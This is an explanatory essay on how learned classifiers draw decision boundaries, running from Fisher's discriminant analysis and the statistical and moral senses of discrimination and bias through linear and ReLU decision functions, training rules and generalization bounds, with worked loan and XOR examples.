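# How learned classifiers separate classes, and why their decision functions are hard to inspect

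## What a classifier is, and two senses of discrimination

A classifier is a function that takes a description of an example and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Email programs use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, hospitals use them to mark scans that may contain a tumour, and banks use them to decide on loans. Engineers build most such classifiers through supervised learning rather than writing the function by hand. They collect past examples with known classes, and a computer adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs match those classes as closely as possible. The result is often accurate and often hard to explain, because no person chose the criteria it uses to separate the classes.

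### A lender's classifier

A lender might want to sort loan applicants into two classes, "repays" and "defaults". The lender has files on 10,000 old loans (the numbers here are invented). Each file is one example. Its input features are measured properties of the borrower, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job, past missed payments and postcode. Its label records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

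The lender randomly splits the files into a training set of about 8,000 and a test set of the other 2,000. A computer fits the function using only the training set. Fitting means choosing values for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. In a simple classifier, these are a weight for each feature, which sets how much that feature counts towards a score, and a constant added to the score, called the offset. The rule that produces the score is the decision function, and the class depends on whether the score is above or below zero.

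The error rate is the share of examples on which the classifier's answer differs from the label. Suppose it gets 240 of the 2,000 test loans wrong, an error rate of 12%. That figure means little without a baseline. If 300 of those borrowers defaulted, a rule that answers "repays" for everybody has an error rate of 15%, only three percentage points higher than the classifier's. The error rate also combines mistakes that harm different people. The 240 might consist of 180 defaulters whom the classifier would have approved, which would lose the lender money, and 60 people who repaid but whom it would have denied a loan.

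A separate test set is needed because a function with enough parameters can almost memorize the labels of its training set and then do badly on new cases. Duda and Nilsson (1965), in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements*, a research proposal to the US Air Force, already listed the error rates on training data and on independent test data as separate standard criteria for comparing machines. But a test set has limits too. Both of the lender's sets come from the same files, which cover only people to whom it once lent money. Neither set has labels for the applicants it refused, and any habit of the old loan officers that shaped the training data also shaped the test data.

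### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a larger function built from the same parts, arranged in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and then applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The results pass to the next layer, and the last layer gives the score. Without the non-linear step, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. With it, a unit can respond to a combination of inputs. In the lender's network, for example, one unit might give a high value only when debts are large and the job is new. A pattern that the network computes on the way to its score is called an internal feature, and no one designs it by hand or gives it a name.

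A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. For most of its training, the examples are passages of text, and the label for each is the word that followed. Suppose the lender writes out an applicant's details as a paragraph and adds the question "Will this person repay, yes or no?" The model scores "yes" and "no", and the lender takes the one with the higher score as the answer. This is a classifier by the definition above, since it takes a description and returns one of two classes. It is unusual because it may never have been fitted to a loan with a known outcome, and because the wording of the question is part of the function. A lender who rephrases the question therefore has, strictly speaking, a different classifier.

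### Discrimination as telling classes apart

In statistics, to discriminate is to tell classes apart. This is a classifier's whole purpose, so a good classifier is one that discriminates well. In law and everyday moral talk, the word means treating people differently on grounds that do not justify the difference. The statistical sense has a fairly precise origin.

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), the statistician R. A. Fisher analyzed 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three species, using the length and width of their sepals and petals. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that would push the averages of two species furthest apart, relative to the spread within each species (Mardia, 2023, *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*). He called this sum a discriminant function, now usually called a decision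 function.

The irises also show how much depends on what one measures. The petals of *Iris setosa* average about 1.5 cm in length and those of *Iris versicolor* about 4.3 cm, while their sepals differ far less. Mardia found that one weighted sum of all four measurements puts 148 of the 150 flowers in the right species. With the two sepal measurements alone, Fisher's rule got 117 right, and three other methods, two of them much more modern, got between 119 and 127. So on these flowers the choice of features mattered a good deal more than the choice of method. (Mardia scored each rule on the flowers that had fixed it, so all of these are training-set figures and probably flatter the rules a little.)

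The method applies to more than flowers. Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, wrote that such a function would discriminate between "any chosen classes", such as species, the two sexes, and plants with more or less desirable progeny. He also showed that you get the same weights if you give each object a made-up number according to its class and fit the measurements to that number, which is close to how labels are used today. People were among the objects classified from the start. Fisher notes that related work by Harold Hotelling and by P. C. Mahalanobis began from the shortcomings of the "coefficients of racial likeness" used by Karl Pearson and his followers. Both of Fisher's papers appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*, whose present publishers warn that prejudice against racial, ethnic and disabled groups often pervaded the work of eugenicists.

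Fisher got his weights by solving equations, but by the early 1960s engineers wanted machines that would find the weights themselves. In *Linear Decision Functions, with Application to Pattern Recognition*, Highleyman (1962) divided a pattern-recognition machine into a receptor, which takes measurements, and a categorizer, which uses them to assign the class. In *Linear Separability of Signal Space as a Basis for Adaptive Mechanisms*, Nilsson (1964) of the Stanford Research Institute listed the idea of discriminant functions among the main contributions of his research programme, as a way of organising knowledge about trainable machines. His book *Learning machines* followed in 1965.

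Duda and Nilsson explain that these machines were "trainable" because a procedure adjusted their weights step by step while they were exposed to typical patterns. The institute had built a large one and tried the techniques on weather prediction. Many of the designs were networks of threshold units, which are cruder relatives of the units in a modern network. Each threshold unit forms a weighted sum and gives one of two outputs, depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. *Origins of Modern Data Analysis Linked to the Beginnings and Early Development* (2008) claims that early neural network research was what people later called discriminant analysis.

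Learned classifiers descend from Fisher's method, but the theory and the data have both changed. By 1965, Duda and Nilsson considered the central questions about single threshold units well answered. They wrote that the theory of networks of such units was still incomplete "despite considerable effort", and proofs were so hard to find that they proposed comparing designs by experiment. *Origins of Modern Data Analysis Linked to the Beginnings and Early Development* points out that Fisher's method assumes that the variables are well known and the relations between them strong. This is true of four measurements of a flower but not of the pixels of a photograph.

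### Where the two senses meet

In Fisher's iris data, the *Iris virginica* specimens came from a different colony than the other two species. Fisher remarked, in a passage that Mardia reproduces, that this "might considerably disturb" both the averages and the spread of their measurements. A function that separates *virginica* from the rest will use any difference between the samples, whether it comes from the species or from where the plants grew, and the measurements alone are not enough to tell which.

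Suppose that 20% of a lender's past borrowers from one district defaulted, compared with 10% elsewhere. The computer will give the district some weight if that improves the fit, just as it would for missed payments, because both are columns of numbers that correlate with the label. Whether the lender may hold either against an applicant depends on facts that aren't in the files, such as what the law forbids, why the district is poor, and whether banks refused to lend there for decades. A procedure that looks for any difference that predicts the label therefore can't tell a permitted difference from a forbidden one, so it can produce discrimination in the moral sense even when nobody acts with malice and the procedure works as designed.

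The lender can intervene by deleting a column or by penalising the classifier for relying on it. Deletion may have little effect because other features can carry the same information (a postcode can reveal a good deal about ethnicity). The more important limitation is that both remedies require someone to name the attribute to be protected. If it has not occurred to anyone that the classifier might treat people with hyphenated surnames worse, for example, the lender will not use either remedy to protect them.

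### Whether sorting people is always discrimination

Some critics draw the two senses closer together. In *Discriminating Systems*, a study of gender, race and power in the AI industry, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) write that "from a high-level view, AI systems function as systems of discrimination", since they differentiate, rank and categorize. They do not quite claim that all classification of people is discrimination in the moral sense, though the strongest reading of that sentence would imply it. They go on to say that discrimination is not evenly distributed, and they object mainly that the harms fall on women, people of colour and gender minorities, who are also scarce among the people who build the systems.

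Still, there is a serious case for the full-strength view. Classes of people are usually drawn up by someone with the power to do so, rather than discovered as species of iris are. West and colleagues argue that systems of classification often support existing power structures and make them look natural. They single out tools that supposedly detect "criminality" from a face. A lower error rate would not answer the objection to such a tool, which is to the sorting itself, so one of their recommendations is to ask whether certain systems should exist at all.

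The reply is that only unjustified differences in treatment count as discrimination. A hospital that sends the most badly injured patients to surgery first sorts and ranks people, but it wrongs nobody. A lender who turns down an applicant whose debts exceed any plausible income has a reason relevant to the loan. If "discrimination" covers these cases as well as a bank that refuses black applicants, the word no longer identifies something objectionable, and we would need a new word for what the bank does. West and colleagues seem to need this distinction too, since they call for rigorous testing of AI systems for discrimination, which makes sense only if a system could pass.

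The reply seems right, but it depends heavily on the meaning of "justify". A lender may consider any feature that improves its profits justified. A borrower whose district is poor because earlier lenders avoided it will disagree, and repayment data can't settle the disagreement. The narrower notion also takes the task as given. It defines partiality as a systematic effect of an attribute on a classifier's decisions or errors that the task does not justify. People can look for partiality in a lender's classifier once they agree on what lending is for. But the notion is of little use when the task itself is indefensible, because the critics' question of whether to build the classifier has to come first.

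### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes more confusion here than "discrimination" does, because engineers, statisticians and critics of AI all use it daily for different things.

In textbooks on neural networks, "bias" means the offset, the constant that a unit or classifier adds to its weighted sum. The term has no moral meaning here. A lender can be stricter with all applicants by changing the offset and leaving the weights alone.

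To statisticians, bias is systematic error. An estimate is biased if its average over many possible samples differs from the true value. A fitting method can also be biased. A plain weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with income, so if the poorest and richest borrowers default most often, it will be wrong for at least one of these groups, whichever sample of loans the lender uses. Fisher used the word in this sense in 1938, when he dismissed statisticians who still worried about bias in estimation as merely unfamiliar with exact distributions.

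In public debate, "bias" nearly always means partiality, as when a classifier rejects women whose records match those of men it accepts. Partiality can occur without statistical bias. For example, a classifier's estimates might match past default rates exactly in every group. If one group defaulted more often because lenders had charged it higher interest for the same loans, the estimates would be correct, but lending decisions based on them would disadvantage that group again.

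Kate Crawford, who co-wrote *Discriminating Systems*, objects to the word "bias" on related grounds in her later book *Atlas of AI*. According to *Kate Crawford's "Atlas of AI"*, a review from HASTAC, a network of scholars in the humanities and technology, she considers the term too narrow because its statistical definition suggests an error in the system, when the supposed bug is more often an integral feature of classification. Her objection is fair against anyone who expects a lower error rate to remove unfairness. It applies less to the notion of partiality, which does not presuppose an error, since a classifier can agree with every label in its test set and still be partial if the labels are partial.

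## The decision function and the boundary it draws

The simplest decision function is a weighted sum. If the input features of an example are the numbers x1, x2 and so on up to xd, its score is

g(x) = w·x + b = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each feature times its weight, and b is the offset. The sign of g(x) determines the class.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0. With two features it is a straight line, and with three it is a plane. With more than three it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane, which people cannot picture.

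### Reading the lender's weights

Suppose the lender keeps only two features and grants a loan when this score is positive:

g = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments) − 4

An applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed one payment scores 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 and gets the loan. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores 8 − 6 − 4 = −2 and does not get it.

This function is easy to read. An extra 10,000 of income adds 2 points, whatever else is in the file. A missed payment subtracts 3 points, which cancels the effect of 15,000 of income. With the current offset, an applicant with no missed payments needs an income above 20,000 for approval, and each missed payment raises that threshold by 15,000. The refused applicant therefore needed more than 50,000. The weights determine the slope of the boundary, and changing the offset shifts the boundary without changing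 its slope.

The size of a weight depends on the units. If the lender records income in thousands, the weight on income becomes 0.2 and every decision stays the same, so a larger weight does not by itself mean a feature is more important. The weights also describe only the classifier. The weight of −3 is the effect of a missed payment on the score, which may differ from its effect on the risk of default.

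### More than two classes

With several classes, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set of inputs where their scores are equal. The two-class rule is a special case in which g is one score minus the other. For a language model that has to answer "yes" or "no", g is the score of "yes" minus the score of "no".

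If every score is a weighted sum, the difference between any two scores is also a weighted sum, so all the boundaries are flat. Each class's region is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Along such a line, the difference between two scores changes at a constant rate, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive everywhere between them. For example, if a lender uses a weighted sum to decide on loans and approves two applicants, it will also approve anyone whose figures lie on the line between theirs.

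### What a weighted sum cannot compute

Some simple rules don't have this shape. A bank might want to flag joint applications that exactly one of the two partners has signed. Let x1 be 1 if the first partner has signed and 0 if not, and define x2 the same way for the second. The score should be positive for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Logicians call this function "exclusive or" (XOR).

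No weighted sum computes it. If g = w1x1 + w2x2 + b did, its weights would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each case:

- neither has signed: −b > 0
- only x1 has signed: w1 + b > 0
- only x2 has signed: w2 + b > 0
- both have signed: −w1 − w2 − b > 0

The four left-hand sides sum to 0, which gives 0 > 0, so no such weights exist. A drawing also shows this, because the point halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is also halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) and would have to lie on both sides of the boundary.

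Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their book *Perceptrons*. A single-layer perceptron is a threshold unit. According to Lehigh University's exhibit page on the book, *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, their critique made neural networks unpopular for a time. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter of course notes from Adam Mickiewicz University, dates the slump that followed to roughly 1969 to 1986. However, the proof covers only a single weighted sum, and a very small network avoids the limit.

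### Two units that compute it

Let f(z) = max(0, z), the non-linear step that replaces a negative total with zero. Engineers call a unit that uses it a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Two of them are enough:

g = f(x1 + x2) − 2f(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5

| x1 | x2 | f(x1 + x2) | f(x1 + x2 − 1) | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

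The unit f(x1 + x2) counts signatures. The unit f(x1 + x2 − 1) stays at zero until both signatures are present, and its weight of −2 then cancels the count. Course slides from Georgetown University use the same layout of two ReLUs. The boundary is now two parallel lines, x1 + x2 = 0.5 and x1 + x2 = 1.5. The positive region is the strip between them, and the negative region is in two separate pieces, which a single weighted sum cannot produce.

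The drawback is that nobody can interpret a weight on its own any more. The weight on x1 is 1 in both units, but the bank can't tell from this whether a signature from that partner raises the score. The signature raises the score if the other partner has not signed and lowers it if the other has. In the lender's function, by contrast, a missed payment lowered everyone's score by 3 points.

The decision function does not uniquely determine the weights. Since f(10z) = 10f(z), an engineer can multiply a unit's incoming weights and any bias by 10, divide its output weight by 10 (so the −2 becomes −0.2), and get the same score for every input.

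Another solution keeps the weights readable. *Discriminative learning of linear decision boundaries*, a lecture from KTH, Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology, describes a weighted sum of new features computed from the old ones, such as the product x1x2. The function g = x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 − 0.5 also computes XOR, and the weight −2 is easy to interpret because the engineer chose the product and knows that it is 1 only when both partners have signed. The last layer of a neural network also computes a weighted sum of new features, but no engineer chose these internal features.

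### Linear in each of very many regions

With two units, a reader can still work through every case by hand. For any input, a unit is either on, when its total is positive and passes through unchanged, or off, when it gives zero. Once you know which units are on, the formula reduces to an ordinary weighted sum without f. In the XOR network, both units are off when x1 + x2 is below 0, and the score is −0.5. Between 0 and 1, only the counting unit is on, and the score is x1 + x2 − 0.5. Above 1, both are on, and the score is 1.5 − x1 − x2.

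A network of such units, however large, also divides the space of inputs into linear regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines these as the largest connected sets on which the function is linear. The function's weights are fixed inside a region and change across its edge, where some unit switches on or off.

The number of regions can grow with the width of a layer because each unit in the first layer switches along its own hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut the space into many pieces. With two input features, ten units give at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions and a hundred units at most 5,051. With ten features, a hundred units can give about 19 trillion. (The general formula, which Montúfar and colleagues take from earlier work on hyperplanes, adds up the number of ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d of the n units,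 where d is the number of features.)

Depth can multiply the count, because a layer can fold the space so that later layers act on several parts of it at once. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1 and a layer of two units that computes

t(x) = 2f(x) − 4f(x − 0.5)

The function t rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. It sends both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.4, so the next layer treats them identically. If the next layer applies t again, the result has four straight pieces, and after L layers it has 2 to the power L. Ten layers use twenty units and give 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of twenty units can give no more than 21. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, works through a version with four units per layer and 4 to the power L pieces. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) states that, in general, such growth requires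 every layer to cut every existing region into at least two parts. Real designs may not meet this condition. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that a narrow early layer limits the number of regions in all later layers, and that a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one if there are more inputs than units.

These figures are maxima, which an engineer reaches by choosing the weights carefully. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added a little random noise to the weights of a network built to have as many regions as possible, most of the regions disappeared. They then trained small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and counted exactly how many regions a straight line through a training image crosses. The count started out about equal to the number of units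 and stayed close to it throughout training. By that rule, a line through the input space of a network with three layers of 64 units crosses roughly 200 regions, far below the exponential maximum. However, the full 784-dimensional space can hold far more regions than any one line crosses.

Nobody has a fast general method for counting the linear regions of a ReLU network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact counting is intractable even with one hidden layer (one layer of units between the input and the score), unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst-case result, so counting the regions of a particular small network can still be feasible. They also found six different definitions of a region in the literature. One of their examples, a network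 with two inputs and six units, has 3, 4, 5 or 7 regions depending on the definition.

The number of regions is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to understand, because neighbouring regions may have almost the same weights and many regions lie far from any decision boundary. But it does explain why the lender's way of reading a function fails for networks. A computer can work out the weighted sum that applies to one applicant, but that sum may not apply to the next one.

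### Decision regions in trained image classifiers

A decision region is the set of all inputs that a classifier puts in one class, and it usually spans many linear regions. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) shows drawings from small problems in which a decision region contains a hole or is split into two parts. Nobody can draw the regions this way for photographs, because even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers have to probe the regions at chosen points instead.

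Researchers measure how close the boundary comes to real images. For a weighted sum, the distance from x to the boundary is the size of g(x) divided by the length of w. For a network, they have to search for the smallest change to an image that alters its class. In well-performing networks, that change is often too small to see. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that the boundary is close to natural images in a few directions and farther away in most.

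In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined how many directions lead from an image to a nearby boundary. They took 100 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 pictures in ten classes. For each image they found the smallest change that altered the class, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and continued this way for up to about fifty directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. In a network with ordinary training, the changes became visible only after the fiftieth direction. Random mixtures of these directions mostly reached the boundary at similar distances. However, the team left out mixtures that exceeded the valid range of pixel values before reaching the boundary, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network, so the reported distances are probably somewhat too short.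 Fifty directions out of 3,072 is still a small share, which fits with the 2020 finding. Training method affected these distances much more than architecture or test accuracy did, so two classifiers with the same error rate can have quite different boundaries.

Although the boundary passes so close to so many images, the regions it separates seem to be connected, unlike the negative region of the XOR network. Fawzi and colleagues took pairs of images that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had put in the same class, and looked for a path between them that never left the class. They tried the straight line first. If it left the class, they moved its midpoint back into the class by the smallest possible change and repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for every pair in three experiments of 1,000 pairs each, including pairs in which one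 image was random noise altered just enough to get the right label. The regions are not convex, though. A random blend of two images from a class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, and a blend of five or more usually did not.

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for holes by trying to fill in loops. If a loop runs around a hole, no surface that stays inside the region can fill it. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a loop, using paths like those of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a mesh of four-sided patches across the loop and checked the label at a grid of points on each patch. A patch passed if all its grid points had the right label, or if its corners did and it was smaller than about half a grey level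 per pixel. They cut each failed patch into four and nudged any new corner with the wrong label back into the class. If patches still failed after fourteen rounds of cutting, they counted the loop as unresolved.

They tried 1,000 loops, one per class, on each of six ImageNet classifiers, and filled all 6,000. To check that the procedure couldn't fill every loop regardless of holes, they also ran it on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of images, they filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had to adjust the scores of the random networks to get a usable variety of classes, so training may not account for the whole difference.

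The result is good evidence against large holes near ordinary images, but weaker evidence about the regions as a whole. The loops came from the first four suitable images in each class, not a random sample. The labels between the checked points are also unknown. When the two researchers resampled two of the finished surfaces more densely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label.

Testing loops also misses pockets of another class inside a region. In two dimensions, such a pocket is a hole, and no surface that stays in the region can fill a loop around it. In thousands of dimensions, a surface can pass around the pocket and fill the loop, so the test finds nothing. A classifier could therefore pass the test on every loop and still have small pockets of inputs that get a different answer from everything around them.

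## How training finds the function, and what a very large training set guarantees

### The perceptron rule

The best-known early procedure for adjusting weights step by step is the perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s. It computes the score of each training example in turn and leaves the weights unchanged if the score has the right sign. If the sign is wrong or the score is zero, the rule adds the example's features to the weights and 1 to the offset when the label is positive, and subtracts them when it is negative. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (2013) also counts a score of zero as a mistake. Without that convention, a machine whose weights all start at zero would never update them.

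Take one positive example, (2, 1), and one negative example, (1, 3), and start with every number at zero.

| Update | Example | Score before | New weights | New offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive (2, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | negative (1, 3) | 6 | (1, −2) | 0 |
| 3 | positive (2, 1) | 0 | (3, −1) | 1 |
| 4 | negative (1, 3) | 1 | (2, −4) | 0 |
| 5 | positive (2, 1) | 0 | (4, −3) | 1 |

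The positive example now scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 and the negative one 4 − 9 + 1 = −4. Both are classified correctly, so the rule makes no further changes. It needed five updates because each correction for one example also moves the other example's score in the wrong direction. Adding (2, 1) raises both scores by 6. Subtracting (1, 3) lowers the negative example's score by 11 and the positive example's score by 6. Each pair of updates therefore leaves the positive example's score unchanged and lowers the negative example's score by 5, until the next addition no longer lifts the negative example's score above zero.

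Novikoff proved in 1962 that this always ends if some weighted sum separates the classes. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states the theorem as a limit of (R/γ)² mistakes, where R is the length of the longest example and γ is the margin, the distance from the separating boundary to the nearest example. The offset is treated as the weight of an extra feature that is always 1. In the proof, each mistake moves the weights at least γ in the direction of the separating solution, so after T mistakes their length is at least Tγ. But each mistake also adds at most R² to the squared length, so the length is at most R√T. Both bounds can hold only while T ≤ (R/γ)². For the two points above, R² is 11 and the largest possible γ² is about 1.03, so the rule makes at most ten mistakes.

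*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so the rule can be quick even with thousands of them. But we can't tell from the theorem which separating function the rule will find. The weights (1, −1) with an offset of 0 would also have separated the two points. And if no weighted sum separates the classes, as with XOR, the rule never stops changing the weights. This happens even if just two borrowers have identical files and one repaid while the other defaulted.

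### Logistic loss and gradient descent

Most real classes overlap, so engineers usually replace the count of mistakes with a loss, a number that measures how badly a score fits its label and that changes smoothly with the weights. The standard choice for two classes is logistic loss. It first turns the score g into a probability for the positive class:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 2 gives 88% and a score of −2 gives 12%. The label y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. If p is the predicted probability that an example is positive, the loss is −ln p when y = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when y = 0. A borrower who repaid (y = 1) adds 0.13 to the total loss if the classifier gave her 88%, and 2.13 if it gave her 12%.

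The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. For a weighted sum it is

(p − y) · x

that is, the predicted probability minus the label, times the example. For the offset it is just p − y. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, computes the gradient again at the new weights, and repeats. The multiple is the step size.

This is close to the perceptron rule, except that the size of the correction depends on the size of the error. At the start of the worked example, p is 0.5, so a step of size 1 adds half of (2, 1) to the weights, while the perceptron rule adds all of it. At the final weights, p is 0.998 for the same example, so the step would add only about 0.25% of (2, 1). Computing the gradient over every example before each step would be slow with a large training set, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which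 estimates the gradient from one example or a small random batch.

In a network, backpropagation starts with the same error, p − y, at the score and works backwards through the layers. The gradient for a weight is the product of the error, the input the weight multiplies, and the effect that the unit it feeds has on the score. A unit in an early layer affects the score through every unit it feeds, so its effect is the sum over those routes. A ReLU that is off for an example has no effect on the score, so that example doesn't change its incoming weights.

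The XOR network from the previous section can serve as a test. Suppose the weight of −2 on its second unit is wrongly set to −1:

g = f(x1 + x2) − f(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5

When both partners have signed, the units give 2 and 1 and the score is 0.5, which is wrong. With p at 0.62 and y at 0, the error is 0.62. The unit that counts signatures raises the score, so the gradient for each of its incoming weights is 0.62 and descent lowers them. The other unit reduces the score, so each of its incoming weights has a gradient of −0.62 and descent raises them. After one step of size 0.1 on all the weights and offsets, the score is −0.24. The network still classifies the other three cases correctly, although the score for a single signature has dropped from 0.5 to 0.07.

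The second unit became a better detector of pairs of signatures, without anyone designing it to, because that reduced the error on one example. All the internal features of a large network arise this way, through millions of small corrections made only to lower the loss. For a plain weighted sum, the loss is bowl-shaped, and descent with suitable steps approaches the minimum. The shape of a network's loss is more complicated, so two training runs can end with different weights.

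### What more data buys

Training reduces the error on the training set, but the lender wants to know the true error, the probability that the classifier is wrong about a new applicant. Relating the two requires an assumption about where applicants come from. The usual assumption is that old and new examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, which fixes how often each kind of example occurs with each label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains this assumption for philosophers.

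For a single function chosen in advance, the errors on n examples then behave like tosses of a weighted coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For the lender's 2,000 test loans, the gap is at most about 3 percentage points with 95% probability, so a test error of 12% means a true error between about 9% and 15%.

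The same calculation is not valid for the training error. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that the result for a fixed classifier does not automatically apply to one fitted and evaluated on the same sample. Training searches many functions for one that does well on the sample, and the function it finds may do well there by luck. Similarly, if 2^20 people (about a million) each toss a fair coin 20 times, on average one of them gets 20 heads.

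A cautious remedy is to ask that the measured error be close to the true error for every candidate at once. Let H be the set of candidate functions and |H| their number. The probability that at least one of them misleads by more than ε cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most |H| · 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for all the functions in H together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the true error differ by at most

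√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the bound in these two steps. For |H| = 2^20 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.3 points with 1,000,000. Halving this bound takes four times as much data. The number of candidates affects the bound much less, because the bound depends only on its logarithm. Doubling |H| adds 0.69 to a sum of 17.6.

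The bound also applies when an engineer trains several classifiers and picks the best on a separate validation set. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) treat this choice as learning with a small H. If the lender tests 20 versions on the same 2,000 loans and keeps the best, the margin of uncertainty grows from 3.0 points to 4.1.

These guarantees require conditions that real lending may not meet. The lender must fix H before seeing the data. New applicants must also come from the same distribution as the old borrowers, which stops being true in a recession or as soon as the lender starts to consider people it used to refuse. Even when both conditions hold, a small gap doesn't guarantee a small error. If no function in H predicts defaults well, training on a million loans will give a more precise estimate of the error but won't make it small.

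### Counting the labellings

A weighted sum can have any real numbers as weights, so its H is infinite and the formula gives nothing. But many different weights give the same answers on the training set, and one can count the sets of answers instead. The information theorist Thomas Cover published the count in 1965. Take n points with d features each in general position, which in the plane means that no three lie on a line. The number of ways to label them that some weighted sum with an offset can reproduce is

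2 × [ C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d) ]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. For the four corners of the XOR square this is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 labellings, and the two missing ones are XOR and its reverse.

With d features, a weighted sum can reproduce every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. The share falls rapidly as more points are added. With ten features and 8,000 training loans, a weighted sum can reproduce fewer than 10^33 of the roughly 10^2408 labellings. Separating those loans perfectly would therefore be very strong evidence of a real pattern, because a weighted sum would almost certainly fail to separate them if the labels were random.

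The VC dimension of a class of functions, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For weighted sums of d features plus an offset, it is d + 1. The central theorem of the classical theory, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it, is that training error approaches true error across the whole class as the training set grows, whatever the distribution, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Bounds on the gap between the two errors are loose in practice. A standard bound used in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* would allow the lender's ten-feature classifier a gap of 31 percentage points with 8,000 loans, and 3.4 with a million.

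Even a weighted sum can memorize when it has many features. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a weighted sum of them can reproduce any labelling of 3,073 such pictures in general position.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether the image networks of the time could memorize their training sets. They replaced the label of every training image in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained with the same settings. One of their networks, a small version of Inception, had about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 training images. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 86% on test images. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training set but only 9.8% on test images, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Training took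 only somewhat longer with random labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels were pure noise.

A much larger training set didn't prevent this. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, a network trained on random labels reproduced 95.2% of those labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and 2n + d weights can give any chosen outputs on n distinct d-dimensional examples. Their construction projects the examples onto a line so that they fall in some order, and has one unit switch on just before each example. It then sets the units' output weights in that order, choosing each one so that the next example gets the right value. Later units are still off at the earlier examples, so setting their weights does not change the earlier outputs. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, a small fraction of the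 number in the Inception network.

The experiment is a serious problem for the classical explanation of why training works. Both runs used the same candidate functions and number of examples, yet the gap between training and test error was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that depends only on the candidate functions and the number of examples must hold for both runs, so it cannot be lower than about 90 points. If each of the 1.65 million weights is a 32-bit number, the finite bound above is about 1,900 points, even though no gap can exceed 100.

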